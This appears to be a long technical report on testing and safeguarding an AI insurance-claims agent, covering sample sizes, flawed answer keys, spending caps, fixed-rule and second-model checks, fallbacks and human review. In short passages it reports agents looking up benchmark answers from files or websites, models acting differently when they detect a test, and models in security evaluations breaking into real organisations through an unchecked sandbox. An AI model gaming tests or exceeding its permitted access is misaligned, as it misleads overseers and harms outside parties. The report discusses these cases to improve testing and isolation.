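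### How many claims are enough

If the agent makes harmful errors at a rate r, and the test claims are independent, the chance that n random claims contain no harmful error is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

If the true rate of harmful errors were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 claims would be about 5%. So if the agent gets through 3,000 claims without a harmful error, the insurer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below its limit. In general, a test of n claims with no harmful errors gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *SignalCount* (2026) uses a version with 90% confidence, which replaces the 3 with 2.3.

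A short trial provides little evidence by comparison. If the agent handles 100 claims without a harmful error, the insurer can conclude only that its rate of harmful errors is probably below 3%. An agent with a rate of 0.5%, five times the limit, would pass that trial 61% of the time.

The required number rises quickly if the test finds any errors. With one harmful error, the insurer needs about 4,700 claims to show the same thing, and with two it needs about 6,300. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives exact figures for a looser standard, a 5% limit at 90% confidence, which requires 45 cases with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two. The insurer should set the number of claims in advance, because testers who can add claims after each disappointing result will eventually get a pass by luck.

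A good agent can also fail the test. If its true rate of harmful errors is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of processing 3,000 claims without one. An insurer that wants such an agent to have a fair chance of passing has to plan a larger test that allows a few errors.

The 95% confidence level is a convention. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) instead derives the number of cases from the stakes. In its example, a regulator thinks a system is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and that releasing an unsafe one would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. To rule out a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, that regulator would need at least 9,204 cases with no harm observed.

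Running 100 claims 30 times each gives 3,000 runs but tests only 100 different claims. Suppose the agent always wrongly refuses a kind of claim that makes up 1 in 200 of the total. There is a 61% chance that none of the 100 claims is of that kind. All 3,000 runs could then show no harmful errors, even though the agent makes five times as many as the insurer allows.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population those questions represent. It also separates variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question. Repeating the questions reduces only the uncertainty caused by variation between attempts.

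Rewordings of one claim don't count as new claims, and 50 claims from the same storm provide less evidence than 50 independent ones. The 3,000 claims should span a whole year, because a sample from July would include no claims for frozen pipes.

For the insurer, a full test might consist of 3,000 random claims run once and 200 awkward claims run five times under each of four conditions (unchanged, reworded, with new data formats and with faults), for a total of 7,000 runs. At the illustrative 30 cents a claim used earlier, the provider would charge $2,100. The other main cost is staff time. Two handlers who each decide all 200 awkward claims, at 12 minutes a claim, would need 80 hours in total. At the illustrative £30 an hour, that comes to £2,400, excluding the time needed to review the agent's errors.

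### What spoils a test

Errors in the answer key can ruin an otherwise sound test. If the insurer's handlers make harmful errors in 4 claims out of 1,000, about 12 of the 3,000 past decisions are wrong. A perfect agent would disagree with all 12 and appear to have four times the allowed error rate. The insurer should have every disagreement reviewed by a senior handler who isn't told which decision came from the agent. The senior handler should also review a sample of the agreements, because the agent may have made the same mistake as the original handler.

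Faulty answer keys also distort measures of confidence. An agent that solves a task and rightly reports high confidence looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the 24 faulty tasks from τ-bench, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

Many testers use a language model as a judge to mark the answers, since people are slow and expensive, but the judge also makes mistakes. The model that labelled failures for Cemri and colleagues found only 77% of the failures that experts had marked. If the insurer's judge missed errors at the same rate, 3,000 claims without a detected error would show only that the error rate was below about 1.3 in 1,000. The insurer would need about 3,900 such claims to show that it was below 1 in 1,000. The International Network advises testers to check a judge's marks against human ones on a representative sample. A simple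 program is better for anything it can check exactly, such as whether the amount paid matches the correct amount.

Test data is often cleaner than real data. Someone preparing the claims may leave out duplicates, claims with missing attachments and emails that the software cut short, and these are the most likely to cause trouble. It is safest to replay the emails exactly as they arrived.

The agent may also look up the answers instead of working them out. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents could reach GAIA's answers in a file stored beside the task, and that some had gone straight to websites hosting copies. They blocked both routes for the final version of their study. In the insurer's test copy, the policy record may still show how a handler settled the claim, so someone must remove every note made after the customer's email arrived.

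The agent should see no sign that it is being tested, since models may behave differently when they detect a test. In GAIA's case, the folder names showed that it was a test.

Faults in the test software can make an agent look worse than it is. In the Princeton study, agents failed every task that involved a certain type of spreadsheet because one software component was missing. If an agent fails every task involving one type of file, that is a reason to check the logs for a software fault before attributing the failure to the model.

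A supplier's demonstration is the weakest evidence, because the supplier chooses the claims and can rehearse them. It may also choose which attempt to show, and almost any model can produce an impressive answer given enough attempts. In "Humanity's First Exam", the small model GPT-6 Luna had 16 attempts at each family of questions. It got at least one right in 98.5% of families, but all 16 right in only 26%.

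Published scores have a related weakness, since the test questions may have been in the model's training data. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The insurer can do the same on a small scale by bringing 50 of its own awkward claims to the demonstration, with customers' names and bank details changed, asking the supplier to run each one five times, and taking away the logs of all 250 runs.

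## Technical safeguards and fallbacks

Suppose the test shows that the claims agent makes harmful errors in 0.5% of claims, five times the insurer's limit. The insurer can wait for a better model or add safeguards to this one. Some safeguards limit the damage from a mistake, some catch mistakes before they reach a customer, and some keep the service running when the model stops working or changes. Each has drawbacks and can itself fail.

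### Limiting the damage

Least permission means giving the agent only the access its task needs. The agent's login to the payment system could allow one payment of up to £500 for each open claim, and only to the bank account on the policy record. The payment system, not just the prompt, has to enforce these limits. They are somewhat inconvenient, since a handler would have to make any payment that goes straight to a plumber. Permissions also tend to grow as staff add access for a new task and forget to remove it, so somebody should compare them with the agent's actual work every few months.

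Tight permissions don't prevent mistakes in the actions they allow. For example, a £400 payment to a genuine customer for a loss the policy doesn't cover would pass every permission check. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents that wrote summaries and follow-up notes in a simulated hospital department. The agents could act only through approved functions, yet 19.4% of their attempts led to at least one serious error, such as recording a finding on the wrong side of the body. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, and nearly half included a misleading document.

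A spending cap limits the total an agent can pay out. Suppose the agent normally pays out £15,000 an hour (an illustrative figure) and the payment system stops it at £25,000 an hour. If a bad prompt made the agent pay £500 on every claim, the cap would stop it after 50 claims, or 24 minutes. Payments must stay stopped until a person restarts them. If the cap reset every hour, the agent could still pay out £200,000 in a day. A cap will also block genuine payments when claims rise after a storm, unless someone on duty can raise it, and it won't stop a few wrong payments a day.

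The insurer can cap the model's cost per claim in the same way. If its software stops processing a claim when that cost reaches $3, ten times the normal amount, the looping policy search described earlier would end after about twelve attempts instead of hundreds.

Delays make some actions reversible. If the insurer sends payments in two batches a day, staff who notice a problem at eleven o'clock can cancel the morning's batch, though customers wait a few hours longer for their money. The agent can also mark a record as deleted and leave a separate program to remove it 30 days later. A delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the delay ends, so it works well against sudden faults but not against a wrong refusal that nobody questions for weeks.

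None of the agent's logins should be able to delete backups, and deleting the live data should not also delete the backups, as it did at PocketOS. Restoring from a nightly copy can still lose a day's work, or 1,000 claims. The insurer should also practise a full restore and time it, because an untested backup may be incomplete or take longer to load than the four hours the service can be down.

### Isolation that someone has checked

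Isolation keeps an agent away from systems it should not touch, such as the real payment service during a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which people wrongly assumed that isolation worked. The Claude models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations, mostly treating them as part of the exercise.

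Anthropic found these incidents only by reviewing 141,006 test runs, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. In September Anthropic reported a total of four such incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to verify that this environment is isolated before every evaluation, keep the keys to the model's API outside it, and monitor runs as they happen. It also advises them to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet access may be false.

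The insurer's equivalent takes a few minutes. Before each test, a staff member uses the agent's login to try to reach the real payment service and confirms that the attempt fails. The check is repeated each time because a network change since the last test could have opened a connection.

### Catching errors with fixed rules

The simplest check is on the format of the model's output. The insurer can require the model to return its decision in fixed fields (pay or refuse, amount, policy number, clause), and a small program can reject anything else, such as an amount of "about £200". This catches malformed output but not a wrong decision in the right format.

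Fixed rules go further by comparing the decision with the records. For the claims agent, a program could check that:

- the policy belongs to the customer who wrote the email
- the date of the loss falls within the period of cover, and a refusal for a lapsed policy matches the dates on record
- the payment is no higher than the invoice, and the items on the invoice add up to its total
- nobody has already paid this claim.

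*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a business system that makes similar checks by matching each extracted value against the source document. Such checks are predictable and fast. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) reports that a check in code takes microseconds, while a check by a model takes seconds and incurs a charge for tokens. It makes sense to run the rules first and use a model only for questions that code can't settle, such as whether a customer's description amounts to "gradual damage". *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends that a rejection by the rules override a model's approval, and never the reverse.

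The table shows what the checks could do for the claims agent if the rules stop 80% of harmful errors and a second model catches 40% of the agent's mistakes but repeats the other 60%. These percentages are illustrative.

| Check | Harmful errors stopped | Error rate that remains | Harmful errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.5% | 5 |
| Second model | 40% | 0.3% | 3 |
| Fixed rules | 80% | 0.1% | 1 |
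| Both, if the second model catches only errors that the rules also catch | 80% | 0.1% | 1 |
| Both, if what one misses is unrelated to what the other misses | 88% | 0.06% | 0.6 |

The rules alone reduce the agent's harmful errors to 1 in 1,000 claims, just short of the insurer's requirement of fewer than 1 in 1,000. The second model is worth adding only if it catches some of the errors that the rules miss.

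A catch rate of 80% is ambitious. In the hospital simulation, 11 fixed rules reduced the share of attempts with a serious error by only about a seventh, from 19.4% to 16.7%, and the difference could have been chance. Adding a model as a second checker reduced it to 13.2%, about a third below the starting point. Eminovic and colleagues found that errors after misleading information came mostly from agents misjudging it. The agents had usually opened the misleading document, and a rule that only checks whether a cited document exists won't catch a wrong conclusion drawn from it. The insurer could reach 80% only if at least four-fifths of its agent's harmful errors involve dates, amounts, identities or other facts that a program can compare.

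The insurer can estimate what share of harmful errors its rules catch by applying them to the errors from its test, but the estimate is very rough when there are few errors. At an error rate of 0.5%, 3,000 test claims produce about 15 harmful errors. If the rules catch 12 of them, the measured catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 96%. Harmful errors that the rules miss would then affect between about 0.02% and 0.24% of claims. The insurer should therefore keep every harmful error it finds, from any source, and rerun the rules on the full collection as it grows.

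Checks also block correct decisions. In the hospital simulation, between 64% and 68% of blocked actions would have caused no violation. If two-thirds of the insurer's blocks were unnecessary, catching four errors a day would mean blocking 12 claims. A handler spending 12 minutes on each would need 2.4 hours, at a cost of £72. That is worth paying to avoid four undetected errors, which would cost £1,200.

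### How often a second model repeats a mistake

The assumption that a second model repeats 60% of the agent's mistakes needs evidence. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on a public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. The 60% figure excludes questions that only one of the two models got wrong, so it is not the share of one model's mistakes that another repeats.

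This figure covers only questions that both models got wrong. If a second model failed on half of the questions the first got wrong, and gave the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it would repeat only 30% of the first model's mistakes. The figure is irrelevant to a choice between paying and refusing, because there is only one wrong answer and two models that are both wrong must agree. The finding that more accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, is more useful because it means that buying two excellent models doesn't guarantee independent errors.

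Newer studies come closer to what the insurer needs. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 models judge whether claims were true. On average, the second model in a pair exposed between 39% and 43% of the better one's errors. However, the researchers got these figures by reading the models' internal activity, which customers of commercial providers normally can't do. When they used the models' yes-or-no answers instead, a typical pair exposed only 1% to 16% of these errors on three of the sets of claims, partly because the models answered yes too often. Pairing models from different families made their errors less similar but hardly reduced the number of false claims that both accepted.

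Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested a setup close to a review of finished work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts, which contained 150 planted errors. The best reviewer, GPT-5.4, found about 40% of the errors in an average session. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come more from using a better reviewer than from using a different one.

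Results for images vary widely. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, asked six small models to check their own answers about medical images, and the models accepted 71% of the wrong ones. All six accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors. On a different visual task, choosing where to click, *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) found that a different model caught 68% to 78% of the remaining errors, while a second call to the same model caught 40% to 50%. By contrast, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models used as judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of another kind of scoring system.

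So 60% is a reasonable planning figure, but the true one could be much higher or lower. Part of the variation comes from how hard the task is. If two models each make errors at a rate q, and φ is the correlation between their errors (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), the share of one model's errors that the other also makes is

q + φ × (1 − q).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models on whether one sentence follows from another. They were wrong 32% of the time on average, and the correlation between their errors was 0.39. With these figures, the formula predicts that a second model would also be wrong in 59% of the cases the first gets wrong, but 32 of those 59 percentage points would arise by chance. With the same correlation and an error rate of 0.5%, the share falls to 39%. The correlation may well be higher for an accurate agent, though, because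 its remaining mistakes are likely to involve claims that are ambiguous or rest on a faulty policy record, which would mislead a second model as well.

The insurer can try several values. If the second model repeats 30% of the mistakes, the error rate falls to 0.15%, and if it repeats 80%, to 0.4%. Neither meets the limit. A second model could meet the limit by itself only if it repeated fewer than 20% of the mistakes, and most of these results are far above that.

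Adding more models brings little further benefit. Kohli's nine judges carried about as much information as two independent ones, and the best single judge matched or beat the majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested failed together on 5.2% of a set of mathematics questions, compared with the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. The 5.2% is only 17 questions, but it suggests that there are some problems that every model gets wrong.

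Two different kinds of check work better together than two of the same kind. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks meant to block dangerous actions by agents. Two models that each missed 10.5% of those actions missed 5.2% when combined, while fixed rules combined with one model missed 1.3%.

A second model also does better with a narrow question than with "is this decision right?". Jin and colleagues had the model identify one visible detail that would separate the proposed answer from an alternative, then look for that detail without seeing either answer. This reduced the acceptance of wrong answers. The insurer could ask its second model what date appears on the plumber's invoice, and have a program compare that date with the policy.

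### Timeouts, retries and circuit breakers

A timeout sets how long the software waits for a reply. Without one, a call to a stalled server can hang indefinitely, and claims pile up with no error message. A very short timeout cancels replies that were about to arrive, and the provider may still charge for them. The insurer can use its own log to choose a value. For instance, if 99% of replies arrive within 20 seconds, it might set the timeout to 30 seconds.

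Retries work well when a service fails only some of the time. Suppose a fifth of calls fail at random, and an insurer needs five successful calls to process a claim. Without retries, 67% of claims would fail. With up to three retries per call, a call fails only if all four attempts do, which happens 0.16% of the time, so fewer than 1% of claims fail. Traffic rises by only about 25%, because most calls succeed on the first or second attempt.

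When a service fails completely, the same retries do harm. Every call becomes four, the original and three retries. If all the provider's customers have set up their software this way, servers struggling to restart receive four times their usual traffic. Retries in several layers multiply. If the claims software makes up to four attempts and the gateway makes four for each, one call can become 16.

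Spacing the retries reduces the problem. The software might wait two seconds before the first retry, four before the second and eight before the third, with a small random variation so that thousands of customers don't all retry at once. It should retry only after errors that may be temporary, such as an overloaded server, and not when the account has no access.

Retrying a payment can make the agent pay twice. The usual remedy is to give each payment a unique reference, so that the payment system pays only once even if it receives the same reference twice. The reference must stay the same across retries, so the claims software should create and store it before the first attempt.

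A circuit breaker is a program that stops calls to a failing service, much as an electrical breaker cuts the current. After five failures in a row, for example, it "opens" and sends new claims straight to the fallback. A minute later it lets one test call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes and normal traffic resumes. Otherwise it waits another minute before testing again. If 500 claims arrived during a complete four-hour outage, the agent would send 2,000 useless calls with three immediate retries per claim, while the breaker would allow about 245. More importantly, later claims would reach the fallback without waiting for a series of timeouts.

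A breaker that is too sensitive will switch to a weaker fallback after a brief disturbance, perhaps many times a day. A breaker also reacts only to failures the software can detect. If the model starts giving polite but wrong answers, the breaker counts every call as a success. The insurer can partly fix this by having the breaker open when the fixed rules reject far more decisions than usual.

### Controlling change

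Version pinning isn't always possible. When Eminovic and colleagues ran their tests in October 2026, OpenAI offered no dated version of GPT-6.1 Sol, so the model behind that name could change. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 through an alias and found that Opus 4.8 had answered 50 of 112 batches of requests. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was the model name recorded with each reply. The insurer should therefore save that name with every decision and have its software raise an alert when it changes.

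A regression test shows whether a change has made the component worse. The insurer keeps a fixed set of claims and runs the agent on them before and after every change to the model, the prompt, the tools or the data format. It then compares the decisions claim by claim, and staff review only those that differ. With 500 claims at 30 cents each, a run costs $150. If ten decisions differ, the review takes a handler about two hours. Some decisions will differ by chance even when nothing has changed, so the insurer should first run the old version twice to see how many differences are normal.

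A set of 500 claims can miss a serious decline. Suppose a change raises the rate of harmful errors from 0.05% to 0.5%. The extra errors would affect two or three of the claims on average, but there is about a 10% chance they would affect none. The set will catch more if it includes the awkward claims from the original test and every claim the agent has ever got badly wrong. The insurer should replace some of the claims from time to time, since staff will gradually adjust the prompt to suit the ones they know.

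Rollback means returning to the last version that worked. The insurer can do this within minutes if it stores the prompt, model version, settings and tool definitions as one package. If staff restore only the old prompt, they may create a combination that nobody has tested. Rollback is impossible once the provider has retired the old model. Rollback also doesn't correct earlier wrong decisions, so the log should show which package was used to decide each claim.

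### Comparing the fallbacks

No single fallback covers every kind of loss. Apart from the claims handlers, the insurer has five options.

| Fallback | Helps when | Does not help when | Main preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second provider | The first provider has an outage or closes the account | Both providers share infrastructure, or one government restricts both | Separate prompts, tests and contract |
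| Older model from the same provider | The provider withdraws its newest model, or that model gets worse | The provider's whole service stops | Prompts and tests, and a watch on retirement dates |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | Outside providers are unavailable | The insurer's own machines or software fail | Hardware, skilled staff, prompts and tests |
| Simple program | Every model is unavailable | A claim requires reading or judgement | A web form and fixed rules |
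| Queue | Nothing else works | Customers can't wait | Safe storage, an order of priority and a record of each claim's last completed step |

A second provider usually offers the best quality, and an older model from the same provider is usually the easiest to add because it uses the same API and contract. The insurer could reasonably keep both because they protect against different events.

A simple program can process a web form, even though it can't understand a customer's email. Suppose 30% of claims are simple enough for a form and a few rules. In a four-hour outage, the program could settle 150 of the 500 delayed claims. The handlers would clear another 100 that day, leaving 250 customers waiting overnight instead of 400. This assumes that customers fill in the form when the insurer asks them to, and some won't.

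A queue is the cheapest fallback, and every service needs one, because even a fast switch to a backup leaves some claims half finished. The queue stores incoming claims until the agent returns, and the agent should then take urgent claims first. At twice its normal speed, the agent would clear 400 waiting claims in a little over three hours while keeping up with new ones, but the provider's usage limits may not allow that speed.

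### Running an open-weight model in-house

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It gives the insurer the most independence, because no provider can switch off a copy on the insurer's own machines. However, it performs worse on some tasks, and the insurer has to run it itself.

The quality gap between open-weight and closed models depends on the task. Chen compared 15 models in mid-2026, including open-weight ones from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate on a broad mix of questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a harder set, and both are closed models. In one of Kohli's narrower language tests, however, the open-weight Qwen3-32B made the fewest errors of the nine models, 28% compared with 32% for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on one of two similar sets of questions. Newer models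 have since overtaken those in both studies, so the insurer has to measure the gap on its own claims.

Hardware also limits the choice. Eminovic and colleagues ran models with 27 billion and 31 billion parameters on their own equipment, compressed to about four bits per parameter. The larger one needs about 16 gigabytes of memory for its parameters. GLM-5.3, another open-weight model in the study, has about 744 billion parameters and would need roughly 370 gigabytes at the same compression, which requires several specialised chips. The insurer would have to keep these chips ready for an outage that might come twice a year, or use them for something else in the meantime. Compression may also slightly reduce accuracy, so the insurer should test the compressed version rather than rely on scores for the original.

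Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, studied failures when people run such models themselves. From 5,302 reports that users of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models filed before late April 2025, they confirmed 705 failures. The program crashed in 61.1% of these, and in 33.9% it kept running but produced wrong output, such as meaningless or repetitive text. The most common causes were problems in the surrounding software and hardware, such as incompatible versions of two programs. Mistakes in users' settings caused about a quarter of the failures.

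These are shares of reported failures, so they can't show how often a self-hosted model fails. People are also more likely to report a crash than a slightly wrong answer. Crashes are visible, and many happen during installation, so the insurer would discover those before an outage. Wrong output is more dangerous in a fallback. By the study's count, about 58% of those failures also came from the environment or the settings. An insurer could therefore choose a good model, install it badly and get poor decisions without any error message. An update to a supporting program could have the same effect months after a successful test.

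### Preparing and rehearsing the switch

A fallback model needs its own prompt and its own tests. It may respond differently to the same instruction, write amounts in another format or call the payment tool with a value missing. A prompt that staff have adjusted for months to suit one model may contain corrections that cause errors in another. The insurer should put each fallback through the same test claims as the main model and hold it to the same limit on harmful errors, or restrict it to the kinds of claim it handles well enough.

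Fallbacks need ongoing maintenance. If the insurer changes its terms of cover and updates only the main prompt, the fallback will apply the old terms when it takes over. An organisation should therefore update and regression-test every fallback whenever it changes the main prompt.

The insurer should also avoid using the same model to check the main agent's decisions and to replace that agent during an outage. Even if the model comes from a second provider, it would then be checking its own work, and the models that Jin and colleagues tested were especially bad at detecting their own errors. The insurer needs a different checker during outages, or should send more claims to people.

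Ticong recommends rehearsing an outage by temporarily removing the main model from a workflow. Staff should be able to finish the same task without requesting new access, rebuilding prompts or waiting for engineers. For the claims agent, a drill could run as follows, first in the test copy and later on live claims:

1. On a quiet morning, an engineer blocks the main model for an hour, during which about 125 claims arrive.
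2. Staff record how long it takes until the fallback completes its first claim.
3. They trace every claim that was in progress at the moment of the switch, and confirm that none disappeared and that no customer received two payments.
4. They check that the fixed rules, spending caps and logs still work with the fallback.
5. The engineer restores the main model, and staff confirm that the queue empties without processing any claim twice.

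An hour's drill can reveal an expired key, a missing permission or a usage limit that nobody raised, but 125 claims are far too few to establish the fallback's error rate. The insurer should repeat the drill after any major change. It should sometimes slow the main model down instead of blocking it, because a service that takes two minutes to answer may not trigger the switch to the fallback.

### The gateway as a single point of failure

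A gateway that switches between providers makes a fallback much easier to operate, but if the gateway stops working, every provider behind it becomes unreachable. A compromised gateway can also expose the keys for all those providers, as the LiteLLM attack showed.

After adding a second provider, the insurer would lose more time to gateway outages than to model outages. In the earlier illustrative figures, two providers that share a tenth of their downtime were unavailable at the same time for about 67 minutes in 90 days. A gateway with 99.9% availability would be down for about 130 minutes in the same period.

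Running two copies of the gateway helps if one machine fails, but a faulty update or a wrong setting can stop both copies. A direct connection from the claims software to one provider avoids that problem. It needs its own key, which the insurer must store outside the gateway. It also needs its own spending cap and log, because the gateway's controls won't apply to calls that bypass it. The drill should include an hour with the gateway switched off.

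## Human review and the ability to work without the component

In a service that relies on an AI component, people catch the component's errors during normal work and do its work themselves when it is unavailable. The insurer might give both jobs to the same claims handlers, but a handler can be good at one and poor at the other. A reviewer has to question decisions that already look finished, while someone handling claims without the component has to work quickly and know how to do every step, from finding the policy to sending the payment.

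The two jobs can also compete for the same hours. Suppose the agent normally escalates 100 claims a day to human handlers. If the agent stops and a weaker fallback model escalates 300, the handlers have three times as much to review on the day when the insurer most needs them for manual work.

### How often reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

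In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed them despite a hidden defect. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions, but they left 43 of 71 hidden defects in place, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the code 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no difference.

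Reviewers trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group whose advice had no planted errors. The gap was probably larger on the three cases with flawed advice, since the scores also include the three cases with sound advice.

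Reviewers catch some kinds of error much less often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The workers caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. The insurer's fixed rules already compare dates and amounts, so the errors left for its handlers will mostly be ones that require understanding the policy terms. Handlers know those terms better than online workers know emissions rules, so they should catch more than 31%, but the insurer has to measure how many more.

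People also overlook errors in one another's work, so automation bias can't explain every miss. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 203 reviewers of scientific papers found about a third of ten major errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a similar rate for physicians, who caught between a quarter and a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients.

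Other evidence is more encouraging for an insurer with experienced staff. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks similar to their own work, and studies that found bias under the same conditions found much less of it than the rest. Many of the other studies used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. Review can also work very well when errors are easy to see. According to *For the record*, it reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A garbled word is probably easier to notice than a well-written refusal that cites the wrong clause.

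The experiments may overstate how well reviewers do in daily work, because errors were much more common in the experiments. The researchers planted errors in at least a third of the cases, whereas the claims agent makes a harmful error in 0.5% of claims. A handler who checks 80 randomly chosen claims a day would see a harmful error about once every two or three days. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but alertness seems to fade quickly.

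### What improves review

Reviewers do better with a warning about the particular case. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Half saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a standard test, plus a score and a traffic light for each piece of advice, both based on ratings from three other models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the advice alone, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial tested the general and case-specific cues together, so they may not have contributed equally to the gain.

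The insurer could use its automatic checks in the same way. A handler who sees "date of loss falls outside the period of cover" knows where to look and doesn't have to search the whole claim, as they would if the message were only "please review".

Showing reviewers more of the AI's reasoning does not reliably help them catch its errors. Explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested ways of displaying a web-browsing agent's work. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tried it found errors faster, but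 their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident the agent was right. For a refused claim, the insurer should therefore put the customer's email and the policy clause at the top of the screen, with the agent's argument below them.

Overruling the agent should be as quick as approving its decision. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people who had to type in a correction for each figure they rejected made fewer rejections, both of wrong figures and of correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, which is a reason not to staff the review team only with people who are enthusiastic about the agent.

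Feedback probably helps too. Participants in the programming study fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing their results. Practice may account for part of the gain. The insurer could place five known wrong decisions a day among the escalated claims, tell handlers it is doing so, and show them afterwards which ones they missed. This would take half an hour of review a day and produce 100 results after 20 working days, enough to estimate the share of errors handlers catch to within about 10 percentage points.

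### The reviewer's load

If each of the 100 escalated claims takes six minutes to review, the daily load is

100 × 6 minutes = 600 minutes, or 10 hours.

One handler working an eight-hour day can properly review only 80 claims, at six minutes each, which leaves 20 over each day. After 20 working days, 400 claims are waiting, and a newly escalated claim waits five working days for review. The handler could clear all 100 claims each day by spending 4.8 minutes on each, and will feel pressure to do so because managers can see a growing queue but can't see that a review was hurried. Two handlers have 16 hours between them, which is enough for an ordinary day but not for the 20 hours of review needed after a storm if escalations double.

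Hurried reviews can undo the benefit of the automatic checks. The earlier estimate that fixed rules would leave one harmful error a day assumes that a handler corrects all four errors the rules stop. If the handler approves one of them by mistake, two errors a day reach customers, well outside the insurer's limit.

The load also depends on how well the agent identifies its own doubtful cases, which accuracy figures don't measure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison in "READY or Not" of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, the first needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the second 29.6%. At 1,000 claims a day, the first would need 96 more reviews, which is more than a full day's work for one handler.

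### Developers who doubled their output

One large study is evidence that overloading reviewers does not soon lead to disaster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the average developer was proposing 44.3 code changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

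The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of changes, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers covered about 84% of changes by the end. Human reviewers handled most of the extra work by approving changes without comment. These approvals roughly doubled, while the typical human reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout.

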